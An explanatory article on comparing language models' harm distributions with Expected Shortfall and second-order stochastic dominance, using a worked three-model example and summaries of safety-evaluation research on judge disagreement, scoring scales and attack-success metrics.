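# Comparing AI systems' harm distributions with second-order stochastic dominance and Expected Shortfall

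## Harm as a distribution of losses

Second-order stochastic dominance is a rule for comparing two uncertain outcomes by their whole distributions instead of their averages. Expected Shortfall is the average loss across the worst outcomes. Both come from economics and financial mathematics, where analysts use them to compare investments and set the capital that banks and insurers must hold. Researchers have begun to apply them to language models, measuring the harm a model causes instead of the money a portfolio loses.

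A harm loss is a number measuring the harm done in one use of a model, where larger is worse. One use consists of one query, one answer and one score. A model with many users produces many losses, most of them zero and a few perhaps very large. Judging whether a new model is safer than an old one therefore means comparing two distributions of losses, and this can be done in more than one sensible way.

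### What is random in a harm loss

Some queries are far more likely than others to lead to harm. The query distribution gives the probability of each query. The evaluator sets this distribution in a test by choosing the prompts, while users set it in deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) approximated the deployment distribution at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew conversations at random from ChatGPT traffic, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They left out enterprise customers, programmatic access and chats with attached files, so their sample covers only part of the models' use.

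The tail of the loss distribution depends heavily on the choice of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models ramble at extreme length or repeat themselves endlessly. The probabilities shifted substantially when they changed the prompt distribution but not the model. They therefore define a behavioural tail by the model, the severity measure and the prompt distribution together. A rate such as one severe loss per ten thousand uses has a definite meaning only for a specified distribution of queries.

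The model's answer to a given query also varies, because a language model normally draws each word from a set of probabilities. The same query can get a refusal now and dangerous instructions an hour later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when each gave a single answer per request, using the most probable word at every step: both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. These percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic, because all the requests were harmful. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces a given harmful output when it answers the query once.

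Then a person, or more often another language model acting as a judge, scores the answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six judge models on the same answers. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, one judge called most answers unsafe where the others did not, and some judges changed their verdicts when the same answer was translated or paraphrased. The judges agreed more about violence. So part of the spread in any set of harm losses comes from the scoring rather than the model under test.

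With the scoring held fixed, the loss distribution is a mixture over queries:

P(L > x) = Σ_q P(q) · P(L > x | q)

Here L is the harm loss and P(q) the probability of query q. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores along the same line:

Var(L) = Var_q(E[L | q]) + E_q(Var[L | q])

The left-hand term of the sum is variation between queries, and the right-hand term is variation between answers to the same query. Suppose a model causes a loss of 100 in 1% of its uses and no loss otherwise. This could happen because one query in a hundred always triggers the harm, or because every query triggers it with an elicitation probability of 1%. The loss distribution is the same in both cases, with a variance of 99, but the variance is entirely between queries in the first case and entirely between answers in the second. Comparing loss distributions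 therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, although someone who deliberately chose harmful queries could trigger the harm every time in the first case and only 1% of the time in the second.

The split also affects how to handle repeated answers. Wang recommends averaging several answers per question, because this makes small differences between mean scores easier to detect. This is good advice for comparing means, but it doesn't suit measuring tails because averaging hides rare, large losses. If every query carries a 1% chance of a loss of 100, averaging many answers per query turns those rare losses into a loss of about 1 on every query.

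### What an average leaves out

In the invented example used below, Z is the benchmark model, already in use, and A and B are candidates to replace it. The same letters also stand for the models' losses, which are in arbitrary units. Converting real harms into such numbers requires additional choices.

| Model | Chance of loss 0 | Loss 10 | Loss 100 | Loss 1,000 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
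| Z | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.989 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 1.1 |

Z's mean is 0.02 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.2, and the other means are calculated the same way. Both candidates have a lower mean than the benchmark, and B is harmless more often than either of the others. But once in a thousand uses, B causes a loss of 1,000, ten times Z's largest loss. B's mean does not show this because having fewer losses of 10 and none of 100 offsets the losses of 1,000.

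*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems together with the organisations that run them, notes that expected loss can be small even when a severe outcome is possible. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes the same criticism of Safe RLHF, a training method that rewards a model for helpful answers while keeping the expected harm of its answers under a limit. B would pass if that limit were set at Z's mean of 1.2.

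Comparing models by their average harm makes sense if units of harm simply add up. Over a million uses, Z causes about 1.2 million units of harm and B about 1.1 million, so on this view B is the better model and focusing on its worst cases is a mistake. But this assumes that a loss of 1,000 is exactly as bad as a hundred losses of 10, which many people would deny when the large loss is a death or irreversible damage. The comparison also requires a reliable estimate of the mean. A loss that occurs in one use in a thousand contributes 1.0 of B's mean of 1.1, so an evaluator whose sample misses it will estimate a mean near 0.1.

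Even rare harmful outputs matter at the scale on which people now use these models. Angell and colleagues point out that a service handling a million queries a day will produce a harmful output with a one-in-a-million probability about once a day on average.

### Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

The p-quantile of a loss is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least p. Finance calls it Value at Risk (VaR). With losses positive, as Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2021), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, write it:

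VaR_p(X) = inf{x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ p}

At least a share p of uses cause no more harm than the p-quantile of harm. The tail level p sets where the tail begins, so at p = 0.99 the tail is the worst 1% of uses.

VaR does badly on the example. It is the same for all three models at 0.95, where it is 0, and at 0.99, where it is 10. At 0.999 it is 100 for Z and A but only 10 for B, so the model with the worst disasters looks the safest. B's losses of 1,000 fill exactly the last thousandth of its distribution, and VaR doesn't measure losses past the cut-off. Burzoni and colleagues report that this weakness was the main reason the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, moved from VaR at 99% to Expected Shortfall at 97.5% for market risk.

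Expected Shortfall (ES) averages VaR over all the levels beyond p:

ES_p(X) = 1/(1 − p) · ∫_p^1 VaR_q(X) dq, for p < 1

Expected Shortfall at level p is the average loss in the worst 1 − p share of cases. At p = 0 it equals the mean, and at p = 1 it is by convention the largest possible loss. Some authors call it Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) or Tail Value at Risk (TVaR).

Take Z at 0.95. The worst 5% of uses consist of 1% with a loss of 100, 2% with a loss of 10, and another 2% with no loss at all. Their average is (0.01 × 100 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.05 = 24. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

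| Tail level p | ES of Z | ES of A | ES of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 19 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 55 | 109 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Many papers use a shortcut, E[X | X ≥ VaR_p(X)], which is the mean of all losses at or above the cut-off. *R-BED* gives this formula. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that it matches the average loss in the worst share of cases when losses are continuous, but can be wrong when many cases have the same loss. Z's VaR at 0.95 is 0 and no loss is below 0, so the shortcut averages every loss and returns the ordinary mean, 1.2, instead of the correct 24. This problem matters for AI evaluation because harm scores often take only a few distinct values. The judge that Angell and colleagues used on harmful requests, for example, can return only five. Finite samples are always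 discrete, which is one reason *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* worked out the theory for discrete losses.

There is little evidence on how often real models behave like B. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and computed both the mean score and ES at 0.95, using the shortcut formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a worse ES (3.782 against 3.499). The paper concludes that averages understate tail risk, but these two are the only pair that the measures rank differently, so the mean would have served almost as well for ranking the eleven models on those prompts. This is perhaps unsurprising, because an average misleads most when severe harm is both very rare and very large, and 901 prompts are unlikely to reveal harm of that kind.

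ES at a single level can also hide differences in the most extreme losses, because it is still an average, only over fewer cases. Burzoni and colleagues compare two normally distributed losses, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125, the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have an ES of about 1.33 at the 0.99 level, but at 0.9975 the first has an ES of about 1.39 and the second about 1.55.

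The remedy is to look at every level. The ES profile of a loss is the curve

p ↦ ES_p(X), for p from 0 to 1

which begins at the mean and climbs to the worst case. The profiles of Z and B cross at p = 0.98, where both stand at 55. Below that level B's is the lower, and above it Z's is never higher than B's. An evaluator who looks only at 0.95 will therefore prefer B to Z, and one who looks only at 0.99 will prefer Z to B.

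### Two orders of dominance

Instead of picking a level, one can ask a model to do at least as well at all of them. Applied to quantiles, this gives first-order dominance. X dominates Y in first order if

VaR_p(X) ≤ VaR_p(Y) for every p

so that losses above any given size are never more likely under X than under Y. A does not dominate Z in this sense. It causes some harm in 5% of uses and Z in only 3%, and at p = 0.96 its quantile is 10 where Z's is 0. The fact that A halves the number of losses of 100 cannot make up for this.

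Second-order dominance (SSD) puts the same demand on the ES profile. X dominates Y in second order if

ES_p(X) ≤ ES_p(Y) for every p

which means that however narrowly one draws the worst share of cases, X's average loss there is no higher. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, developed the quantile form of the order on which this version rests. Since ES is an average of quantiles, first-order dominance implies second-order dominance. The reverse fails, as A is about to show.

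The table's four rows cannot show that a claim holds for every p, but a running total can. The total adds up loss times probability, from each model's worst uses to its harmless ones. Over the worst 0.5% of uses, both models have a loss of 100 per use, so the totals are equal. Over the next 0.5%, Z's loss is still 100 and A's is only 10, so Z's total becomes larger by 0.005 × 90 = 0.45. From there to the worst 3%, both losses are 10 and the gap stays the same. Between 3% and 5%, A's loss is still 10 while Z's is zero, so the gap narrows by 0.2 to 0.25. Neither total grows after that, and the final gap of 0.25 equals the difference between the models' means. A's total therefore never exceeds Z's. Dividing each total by the share of uses it covers gives ES, so A's ES is no higher than Z's at every p, and A dominates Z in second order.

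With B and Z, neither dominates the other, because their profiles cross. Dominance is only a partial order: for some pairs of models it gives no ranking at all. First-order dominance leaves more pairs unranked than second-order dominance does, and this happens with real models too. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, compared language models on scores from 5,000 samples and found no clear order among the quantile curves, while the curves of tail averages ranked the models more clearly. (In their work a higher score is better, so the inequalities run the other way.)

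### What risk-averse evaluators agree on

SSD has a second definition, older than the one by tail averages, which explains why anyone should care about it. Let u be a utility function that is increasing and concave, the standard description of a person who prefers more to less and dislikes risk. X dominates Y in second order exactly when

E[u(−X)] ≥ E[u(−Y)] for every increasing concave u

The minus signs are there because X and Y are losses. It is easier to think of a function w that measures how bad each loss is, where each further unit of harm counts at least as much as the one before. SSD then means that E[w(X)] ≤ E[w(Y)] for every such w. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) states that this condition is equivalent to X having an ES no higher than Y's at every level. So if A dominates Z, every risk-averse evaluator finds A at least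 as good as Z, and evaluators don't have to settle how risk-averse to be.

Suppose three evaluators weigh the losses in the example differently. The first averages the losses themselves and gets 1.2 for Z, 0.95 for A and 1.1 for B. The second averages the squared losses, which gives large harms much more weight, and gets 102, 54.5 and 1,001. The third averages only the part of each loss above 10 and gets 0.9, 0.45 and 0.99. All three prefer A to Z, but only the first prefers B to Z.

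A person who cares only whether any harm occurs, and not how much, will prefer Z to A, because Z has a 3% chance of causing harm and A has a 5% chance. This view is coherent but not risk-averse, since it treats a loss of 100 as no worse than a loss of 10. First-order dominance is much harder to meet than second-order dominance because it requires the agreement of everyone who prefers less harm to more, including this person, whatever their attitude to risk.

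Guan and colleagues also recall a classic result that explains the agreement. One can always turn the dominating loss into the dominated one by adding a gamble that, on average, never helps. For example, suppose that of 1,000 uses of A, 45 lead to a loss of 10 and 5 to a loss of 100. Changing 20 of the losses of 10 to 0 and another 5 to 100 gives Z, which has 970 harmless uses, 20 losses of 10 and 10 losses of 100. The change removes 200 units of harm and adds 450. Because it makes losses both larger on average and more spread out, no risk-averse person would accept it.

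These definitions allow two ways of judging a new model. An evaluator can fix a benchmark and require the new model's ES profile to be no higher than the benchmark's at any level, which admits A and rejects B. Or the evaluator can sample queries like those users send, estimate ES at one or a few chosen levels, and compare the result with a limit or with the old model. Parts of this second approach are already in use. Abhishek and colleagues propose ES at 0.95 as a filter for choosing models, though on a fixed set of prompts. Williams and colleagues sample real conversations, but they measure how often misbehaviour occurs rather than the average severity of the worst cases. The second approach is less strict than requiring full dominance, and its result depends on the level chosen. When the comparison is with Z, both A and B pass at 0.95, but only A passes at 0.99.

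## Turning harm scores into losses

The losses of Z, A and B were given. A real evaluation starts with scored answers, which evaluators must convert into losses before they can compare distributions. They have to decide what counts as one case, which cases to include, how much of the harm to attribute to the model, and how much worse one harm is than another. Each of these decisions can change which model ranks better.

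### Units and denominators

So far, each case has been one query with one answer, but a case could equally be a whole conversation or everything one person does with the model in a month. *R-BED* asks evaluators to state an exposure unit, such as a request, a session, a transaction or a decision, with every rate or loss. The choice of unit matters because harms can cluster, and when they do, the unit changes the tail of the loss distribution.

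Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers, in 100 conversations of ten answers each. A causes five losses of 100 and Z causes ten. A's five all occur in one conversation, with a user who carries on after the model starts to misbehave. Z's ten occur in ten different conversations, and its losses of 10 occur in others. The worst 1% of conversations then has a loss of at least 500 under A and 100 under Z, so A dominates Z per answer but not per conversation. If all the answers were independent of one another, dominance per answer would imply dominance per conversation for conversations of a fixed length. It fails here because A's large losses are clustered.

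The same response can have different losses for different users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) instructs its judge to rate the likelihood of harm to a particular user from 1 to 7, separately from the severity of the harm. Advice to take on a large debt gets a 7 for likelihood if the user has no income. A test set of prompts with no information about the user leaves this variation out.

Published comparisons sometimes mix units. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the usual measure of how often testers get a model to misbehave. In one comparison it discusses, a method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31. The higher score judged each request by the best of 392 answers, while the lower score allowed one answer per request. A request that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the two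 scores provide little evidence about which method works better.

The denominator needs the same care. *R-BED* distinguishes five quantities: everything the activity puts at risk, the part where the system's output influenced a decision, the decisions affected by a failure, the decisions where harm followed, and the loss beyond a stated baseline. For an AI agent that issues refunds, these might be all refunds, the refunds the agent handled, those it got wrong, the wrong ones that cost somebody money, and the money lost beyond what human clerks would have lost.

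Changing the denominator also changes what "the worst 5%" refers to. Suppose B and Z both do no harm on the same 80% of queries, and an evaluator drops those queries to save money. The worst 5% of the remaining uses are the worst 1% of the original ones. On the full set, ES at 0.95 is 22 for B and 24 for Z. On the trimmed set it is 109 for B and 100 for Z, so the preference switches from B to Z. Second-order dominance doesn't have this problem, because adding the same share of harmless uses to both distributions, or removing it from both, never changes whether one ES profile lies below the other.

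Dominance no longer holds if the denominator differs between the models. For instance, B has a lower average loss per use than Z (1.1 versus 1.2) but a higher average loss per harmful answer (1.1 / 0.011 = 100 versus 1.2 / 0.03 = 40).

### Harm that would have happened anyway

A model that repeats what any search engine would have turned up may add no harm at all. *R-BED* therefore defines an incremental loss:

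incremental loss = loss with the system − loss in the baseline

The evaluator has to state the baseline, which might be a world without AI or one where the user turns to another model that is already available. The difference in harm from that baseline can be negative, for example when a model talks somebody out of a dangerous plan. *R-BED* adds that calling this difference an effect of the system requires a study design that supports a causal claim.

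Suppose Z's losses of 100 all come from instructions that the user would otherwise have found elsewhere and put to the same use, while A's come from instructions available nowhere else. Z's losses of 100 then become 0, leaving Z with a 2% chance of a loss of 10, against A's 4.5% chance of 10 and 0.5% chance of 100, so Z dominates A, even in first order. A judge model that is given only the answers cannot detect this difference in whether the instructions were available elsewhere.

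### From a harmful answer to harm in the world

Most test scores describe answers, and an answer harms nobody until somebody acts on it. *R-BED* splits the expected loss from a given kind of failure into three factors:

E[L] = P(F) · P(H | F) · E[S | F, H]

F is the event that the system fails, H is the event that harm follows despite the safeguards around the system, and S is the severity of that harm. Each factor needs its own evidence. Scoring answers can at best inform P(F), while estimating P(H | F) requires testing the safeguards after a failure has occurred. The formula also leaves out misuse and harm from a system that does exactly what its designers intended. *R-BED* treats both separately.

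*R-BED* allows VaR or ES only where there is "a defensible loss distribution", and otherwise asks for bounds and stress scenarios. A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event and lists its assumptions, but needs no probability. If the possible consequences are severe or irreversible and nobody has worked through such a scenario, the claim that the system could withstand one stays unresolved, however good the average is. Nobody has yet tested whether this proposal improves decisions. Applied literally, it would exclude the ES figures of Abhishek and colleagues, who describe their harm scores as ordinal and not as calibrated probabilities. That seems harsh for a paper that only set out to compare models, but it is the right standard for anyone who wants to read an ES figure as an amount of harm.

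Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, concentrate on the step between the answer and the act. They divide the path to harm into four stages: a user gets past the model's safeguards, the model supplies useful information, the user carries out the instructions, and harm results. Existing measures, they argue, neglect the third stage. Their own measure is

Expected Harm = Severity × P(execution | response)

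A language model rates each threat from 1 to 5 for severity and for difficulty of execution, which covers expertise, equipment, time and legality. Human annotators check the difficulty ratings. A higher difficulty rating means a lower assumed likelihood that anyone carries out the threat.

The models were more likely to refuse requests that would be very hard to carry out than easy ones, which is backwards by this measure. At severity level 3, one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models complied with 34.4% of the requests in the lowest cost class and none in the highest. Harmful requests in two large collections of real chats had average costs of only 1.35 and 1.13, while the average for four common test sets was about 1.47 times as high. Tests built from such sets therefore give a lot of weight to threats that few users could carry out.

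The general idea is sound, but the measure is hard to use as a loss, partly because its definition requires only that likelihood fall as cost rises. The definition doesn't specify whether a threat at cost 5 is half as likely as one at cost 1 or a million times less likely, and the ranking of threats depends heavily on how fast likelihood falls.

The other difficulty is that the product is an average, so it hides rare, large losses, just as averaging repeated answers does. Suppose a model gives an answer with a severity of 1,000 in 1% of its uses, and the user has a 1% chance of acting on it. The expected harm of each such answer is 10. If the evaluator uses 10 as the loss, ES is 10 at both the 0.99 and 0.9999 levels. In actual use, the model causes a loss of 1,000 once in ten thousand uses, so ES is 10 at 0.99 but 1,000 at 0.9999. To compute tail measures, the evaluator has to keep both possible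 outcomes, harm and no harm, with their probabilities.

For biological threats, *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses a model's outputs to estimate how often an attempt would succeed, and historical casualty figures to estimate the number of victims. This requires many more assumptions than a judge's rating, and past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. But it measures loss in casualties, so a loss of 20 is twice as large as a loss of 10, which isn't true of severity ratings of 4 and 2.

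### The scale can reverse the result

Chen and colleagues' severity scale runs from 1 for low harm to 5 for catastrophe. Using those numbers as losses treats a catastrophe as five times as bad as a low harm. Few people would defend that ratio, and the choice of loss values affects first- and second-order dominance differently.

*Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) states first-order dominance and SSD using functions of the loss. SSD requires E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every increasing and convex u, like the functions w used earlier to weigh losses. First-order dominance requires the same inequality for every increasing u. Guan and colleagues mention that actuaries call SSD for losses stop-loss order.

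Suppose we replace each loss x with g(x), where g is an increasing function. Averaging u over the new losses is the same as averaging u(g(x)) over the old ones. If u and g are increasing, u(g(x)) is too, so any increasing rescaling preserves first-order dominance. If both are also convex, u(g(x)) is convex, so any increasing convex rescaling preserves SSD. If g is instead concave, and so flattens out at high losses, u(g(x)) may not be convex, and SSD can fail.

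It does fail for A and Z on the scale log(1 + loss), which people often use for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. With natural logarithms, a loss of 10 becomes 2.40 and a loss of 100 becomes 4.62. The means are

Z: 0.02 × 2.40 + 0.01 × 4.62 ≈ 0.094
A: 0.045 × 2.40 + 0.005 × 4.62 ≈ 0.131

A's mean is now higher than Z's, and since the mean is the ES at p = 0, A no longer dominates Z. Z doesn't dominate A either, because A still has the lower ES at the 0.99 level, 3.51 against 4.62. At 0.95, however, A's ES is higher, 2.62 against 1.88. An evaluator who measures only at 0.95 would therefore choose A on the original scale and Z on the logarithmic one.

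How steep does the scale have to be for A to win? Let a small loss count a and a large one b, with harmless uses at 0. Within the worst 1% of uses, A has small losses in half the places where Z has large ones, which saves 0.005 × (b − a). Further down, A has small losses in another 2% of uses where Z has none, which costs 0.02 × a. A dominates Z exactly when the saving covers the cost:

0.005 × (b − a) ≥ 0.02 × a, or b ≥ 5a

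So A dominates Z if and only if the large harm is at least five times as bad as the small one. A therefore dominates Z on the original scale, where the ratio is 10, but not on the logarithmic scale, where it is about 1.9.

### Scores with an order but no spacing

The judge that Angell and colleagues used returns one of five scores, and five-point scales are commonly written as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A score of 0.75 is worse than 0.5, but nobody has established that the step from 0.5 to 0.75 represents as much harm as the step from 0 to 0.25. Any average of the scores, including ES, treats these steps as equal.

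On this scale, the ratio between two nonzero scores is at most 4, so A cannot dominate Z, whichever two different nonzero grades the judge gives to the small and the large harm. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, set low, medium and high severity at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so their ratio is at most 3 (they also reduce the score when an answer carries a legal or ethical disclaimer). Abhishek and colleagues convert ratings of 1 to 10 with (x − 1)/9, stating the assumption that neighbouring ratings are equally far apart. The ratio can then reach 9, so A could dominate Z. Whether A dominates Z may thus depend on how many grades the judge's designer provided.

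A short scale also has a maximum score, so it can hide differences between large losses. For example, the five-grade judge might give 0.25 to a loss of 10, and 1 to losses of both 100 and 1,000.

| Scale | 10, 100 and 1,000 become | Mean of Z | Mean of A | Mean of B | A dominates Z? | B dominates Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 100; 10,000; 1,000,000 | 102 | 54.5 | 1,001 | yes | no |
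| Original loss | 10; 100; 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.1 | yes | no |
| log(1 + loss) | 2.40; 4.62; 6.91 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.031 | no | no |
| Five grades | 0.25; 1; 1 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.0035 | no | yes |

In the last row, worryingly, B, the model with the disasters, now dominates Z, even in first order, because the judge gives losses of 100 and 1,000 the same grade. Although rescaling cannot destroy first-order dominance, it can create it by merging different harms. Bounded scores also distort tail estimates extrapolated from a sample.

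The results of Abhishek and colleagues include a real but small example of a reversal. They report the average over the worst 5% of prompts on two scales, a compounded harm score H between 0 and 1 and its transform −log(1 − H). Qwen3-235B does slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on H, 0.967 against 0.971, but Gemini does better on the transformed scale, 3.868 against 3.895. Because the transform is increasing and convex, it preserves dominance, so Qwen cannot have dominated Gemini on H, even though its worst-5% average was lower. No other pair of the eleven models visibly changes places, which suggests that the scale matters most when two models are close.

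Economists have debated the same question about happiness surveys, where people answer on a scale of a few steps. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) states that a ranking of two groups by their mean answers holds under every increasing rescaling if and only if one group dominates the other in first order. The same condition applies to harm grades. *R-BED* advises against averaging ordinal harms and suggests estimating the probability that harm reaches a stated level or worse. Comparing those probabilities at every level is a test of first-order dominance.

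A and Z remain unranked on that test. An evaluator can accept that or argue about how to space the harm grades. Ranking them only requires agreement that the large harm is at least five times as bad as the small one, which is far easier than agreeing on a number for each. With more grades, the evaluator can test SSD on the flattest scale that anyone is prepared to defend. If A dominates on that scale, it also dominates on every increasing convex rescaling of it.

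### How much scorers disagree

All this assumes that the scorer at least ranks the answers correctly. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Counts as Attack Success?* by giving identical answers to eight automatic evaluators from published papers. The answers came from two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both put under the same attack. Across evaluators and models, the share of answers counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, which is no real difference.

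Two evaluators disagreed about which model was worse. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The classifier had missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and fake reviews. The moderation tool, which reads the answer without the request, had flagged Llama-3's refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. Using one judge's ratings from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

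The most important result for studying tails is that the evaluators disagreed on most of the answers that the human annotator had labelled harmful. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 labelled harmful. Agreement over the whole sample looks high because most answers are easy to classify, but the tail consists mainly of hard ones. The labels come from one person and may be wrong, and Wan and colleagues treat them only as a reference point.

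People can be inconsistent when they rate harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at a dataset in which annotators had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and picked out three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. With only three pairs, the exact percentage isn't very reliable, and the researchers themselves decided which prompts were equivalent. But the errors didn't cancel out, because the less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

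Even scoring errors that cancel out on average will distort the tail. Suppose every answer deserves a score of 50, and a scorer gives 0 or 100 with equal probability. The mean is still 50, but the worst half of the scores averages 100 instead of 50. Such noise never lowers ES and usually raises it, so a model whose answers are harder to score can look more dangerous in the tail than it is.

### Does a comparison need less?

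Abhishek and colleagues reply to much of this by noting that they offer their scores for comparing models under a fixed procedure and make no claim about rates of harm in the world. The argument is that if the same judge is too strict with both models, its strictness doesn't affect the comparison.

Multiplying all losses by the same positive constant, even an unknown one, or adding the same amount to each does not change SSD comparisons. Rankings of models can also be more stable than the individual scores behind them. Abhishek and colleagues' three judges agreed only moderately on which prompts had drawn the worst answers, but leaving out any one judge hardly changed the ranking of the eleven models by tail risk.

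Still, a distortion can affect both models alike without canceling out. The logarithmic scale treated A and Z the same way but removed A's dominance. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes the same problem in the happiness literature. Even if everyone translates feelings into answers by the same rule, the ranking of two groups by mean happiness can reverse depending on the rule.

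Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens if the errors are not common to both models. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for two models, and TPR is larger than FPR, the measured difference in harm rates is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. Equal accuracy on both models is not enough to prevent a false difference. In one counterexample, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of one model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90%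 and 30% for the other.

In practice, a judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Of the 45 answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and the human annotator did not, 34 came from Llama-3. A new model is likely to differ in style from the one it replaces, so there is little reason to expect equal error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model, and Wan and colleagues suggest reporting the comparison under more than one evaluator.

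When harms are rare, a very small difference in the judge's error rates on two systems can change the result of a comparison. If the judge gave a loss of 100 to one in every 350 of A's harmless answers, and made no such mistake with Z, A's measured mean would rise from 0.95 to about 1.22. This is above Z's mean of 1.2, so A would fail a test it should pass.

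## The benchmark's losses as a limit for a new model

Second-order dominance gives only a yes-or-no answer. A developer whose model fails against the benchmark will also want to know how far it is from passing, and an evaluator may want a limit stricter or looser than the benchmark's own losses. Burzoni and colleagues address both needs with a measure called adjusted Expected Shortfall.

### Adjusted Expected Shortfall

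The evaluator starts with a target profile g, a curve that sets the highest acceptable ES at each tail level from 0 to 1. The curve may rise or stay level as p rises, but it may not fall. It may also be infinite at some levels, which means that there is no limit there. A loss X is acceptable if its ES profile never goes above the curve:

ES_p(X) ≤ g(p) for every p

All the losses that meet this condition make up the acceptance set. The adjusted ES of X is the largest gap between the two curves:

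ES^g(X) = sup_p {ES_p(X) − g(p)}

Here sup, the supremum, means the largest gap, or the value the gaps approach if there is no largest one. X is acceptable if the result is 0 or less. Ordinary ES at a single level is a special case, with a target of 0 up to that level and no limit beyond it.

Setting g(p) = ES_p(Z) turns the benchmark's losses into the limit. X is then acceptable exactly when it dominates Z in second order. Theorem 4.2 of the paper extends this from the pass mark to the whole measure, and the proof rests on one property of ES: if every loss falls by the same amount m, ES falls by m at every level. So X − m dominates Z exactly when

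ES_p(X) − m ≤ ES_p(Z) for every p

which means that m must be at least as large as every gap between the two profiles. The smallest such m is the supremum of the gaps. Adjusted ES against Z is therefore the smallest amount that one must subtract from every loss of X to make the result dominate Z.

The theorem also implies that Z is the worst loss in the acceptance set, since every other loss in the set dominates it. Conversely, if a risk measure respects second-order dominance, falls by m when every loss falls by m, and has a worst loss among those it accepts, then it is adjusted ES with that loss as the benchmark. Choosing a benchmark therefore means choosing the worst loss distribution that one is willing to accept.

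For the two candidates, the gaps at four levels are:

| Tail level p | ES of A minus ES of Z | ES of B minus ES of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | −5 | −2 |
| 0.99 | −45 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 900 |

No other level has a larger gap, so the adjusted ES is 0 for A, which passes with no margin, and 900 for B, which fails.

A's score is 0 because its largest loss is 100, the same as Z's. Since ES at p = 1 is the largest possible loss, adjusted ES can never be lower than the difference between the two models' largest losses. A's score would still be 0 if its losses of 100 became ten times rarer, but if those losses rose to 101, A would fail with a score of 1. If a harm scale has a top grade and both the model and the benchmark sometimes reach it, the model's score can't be lower than 0.

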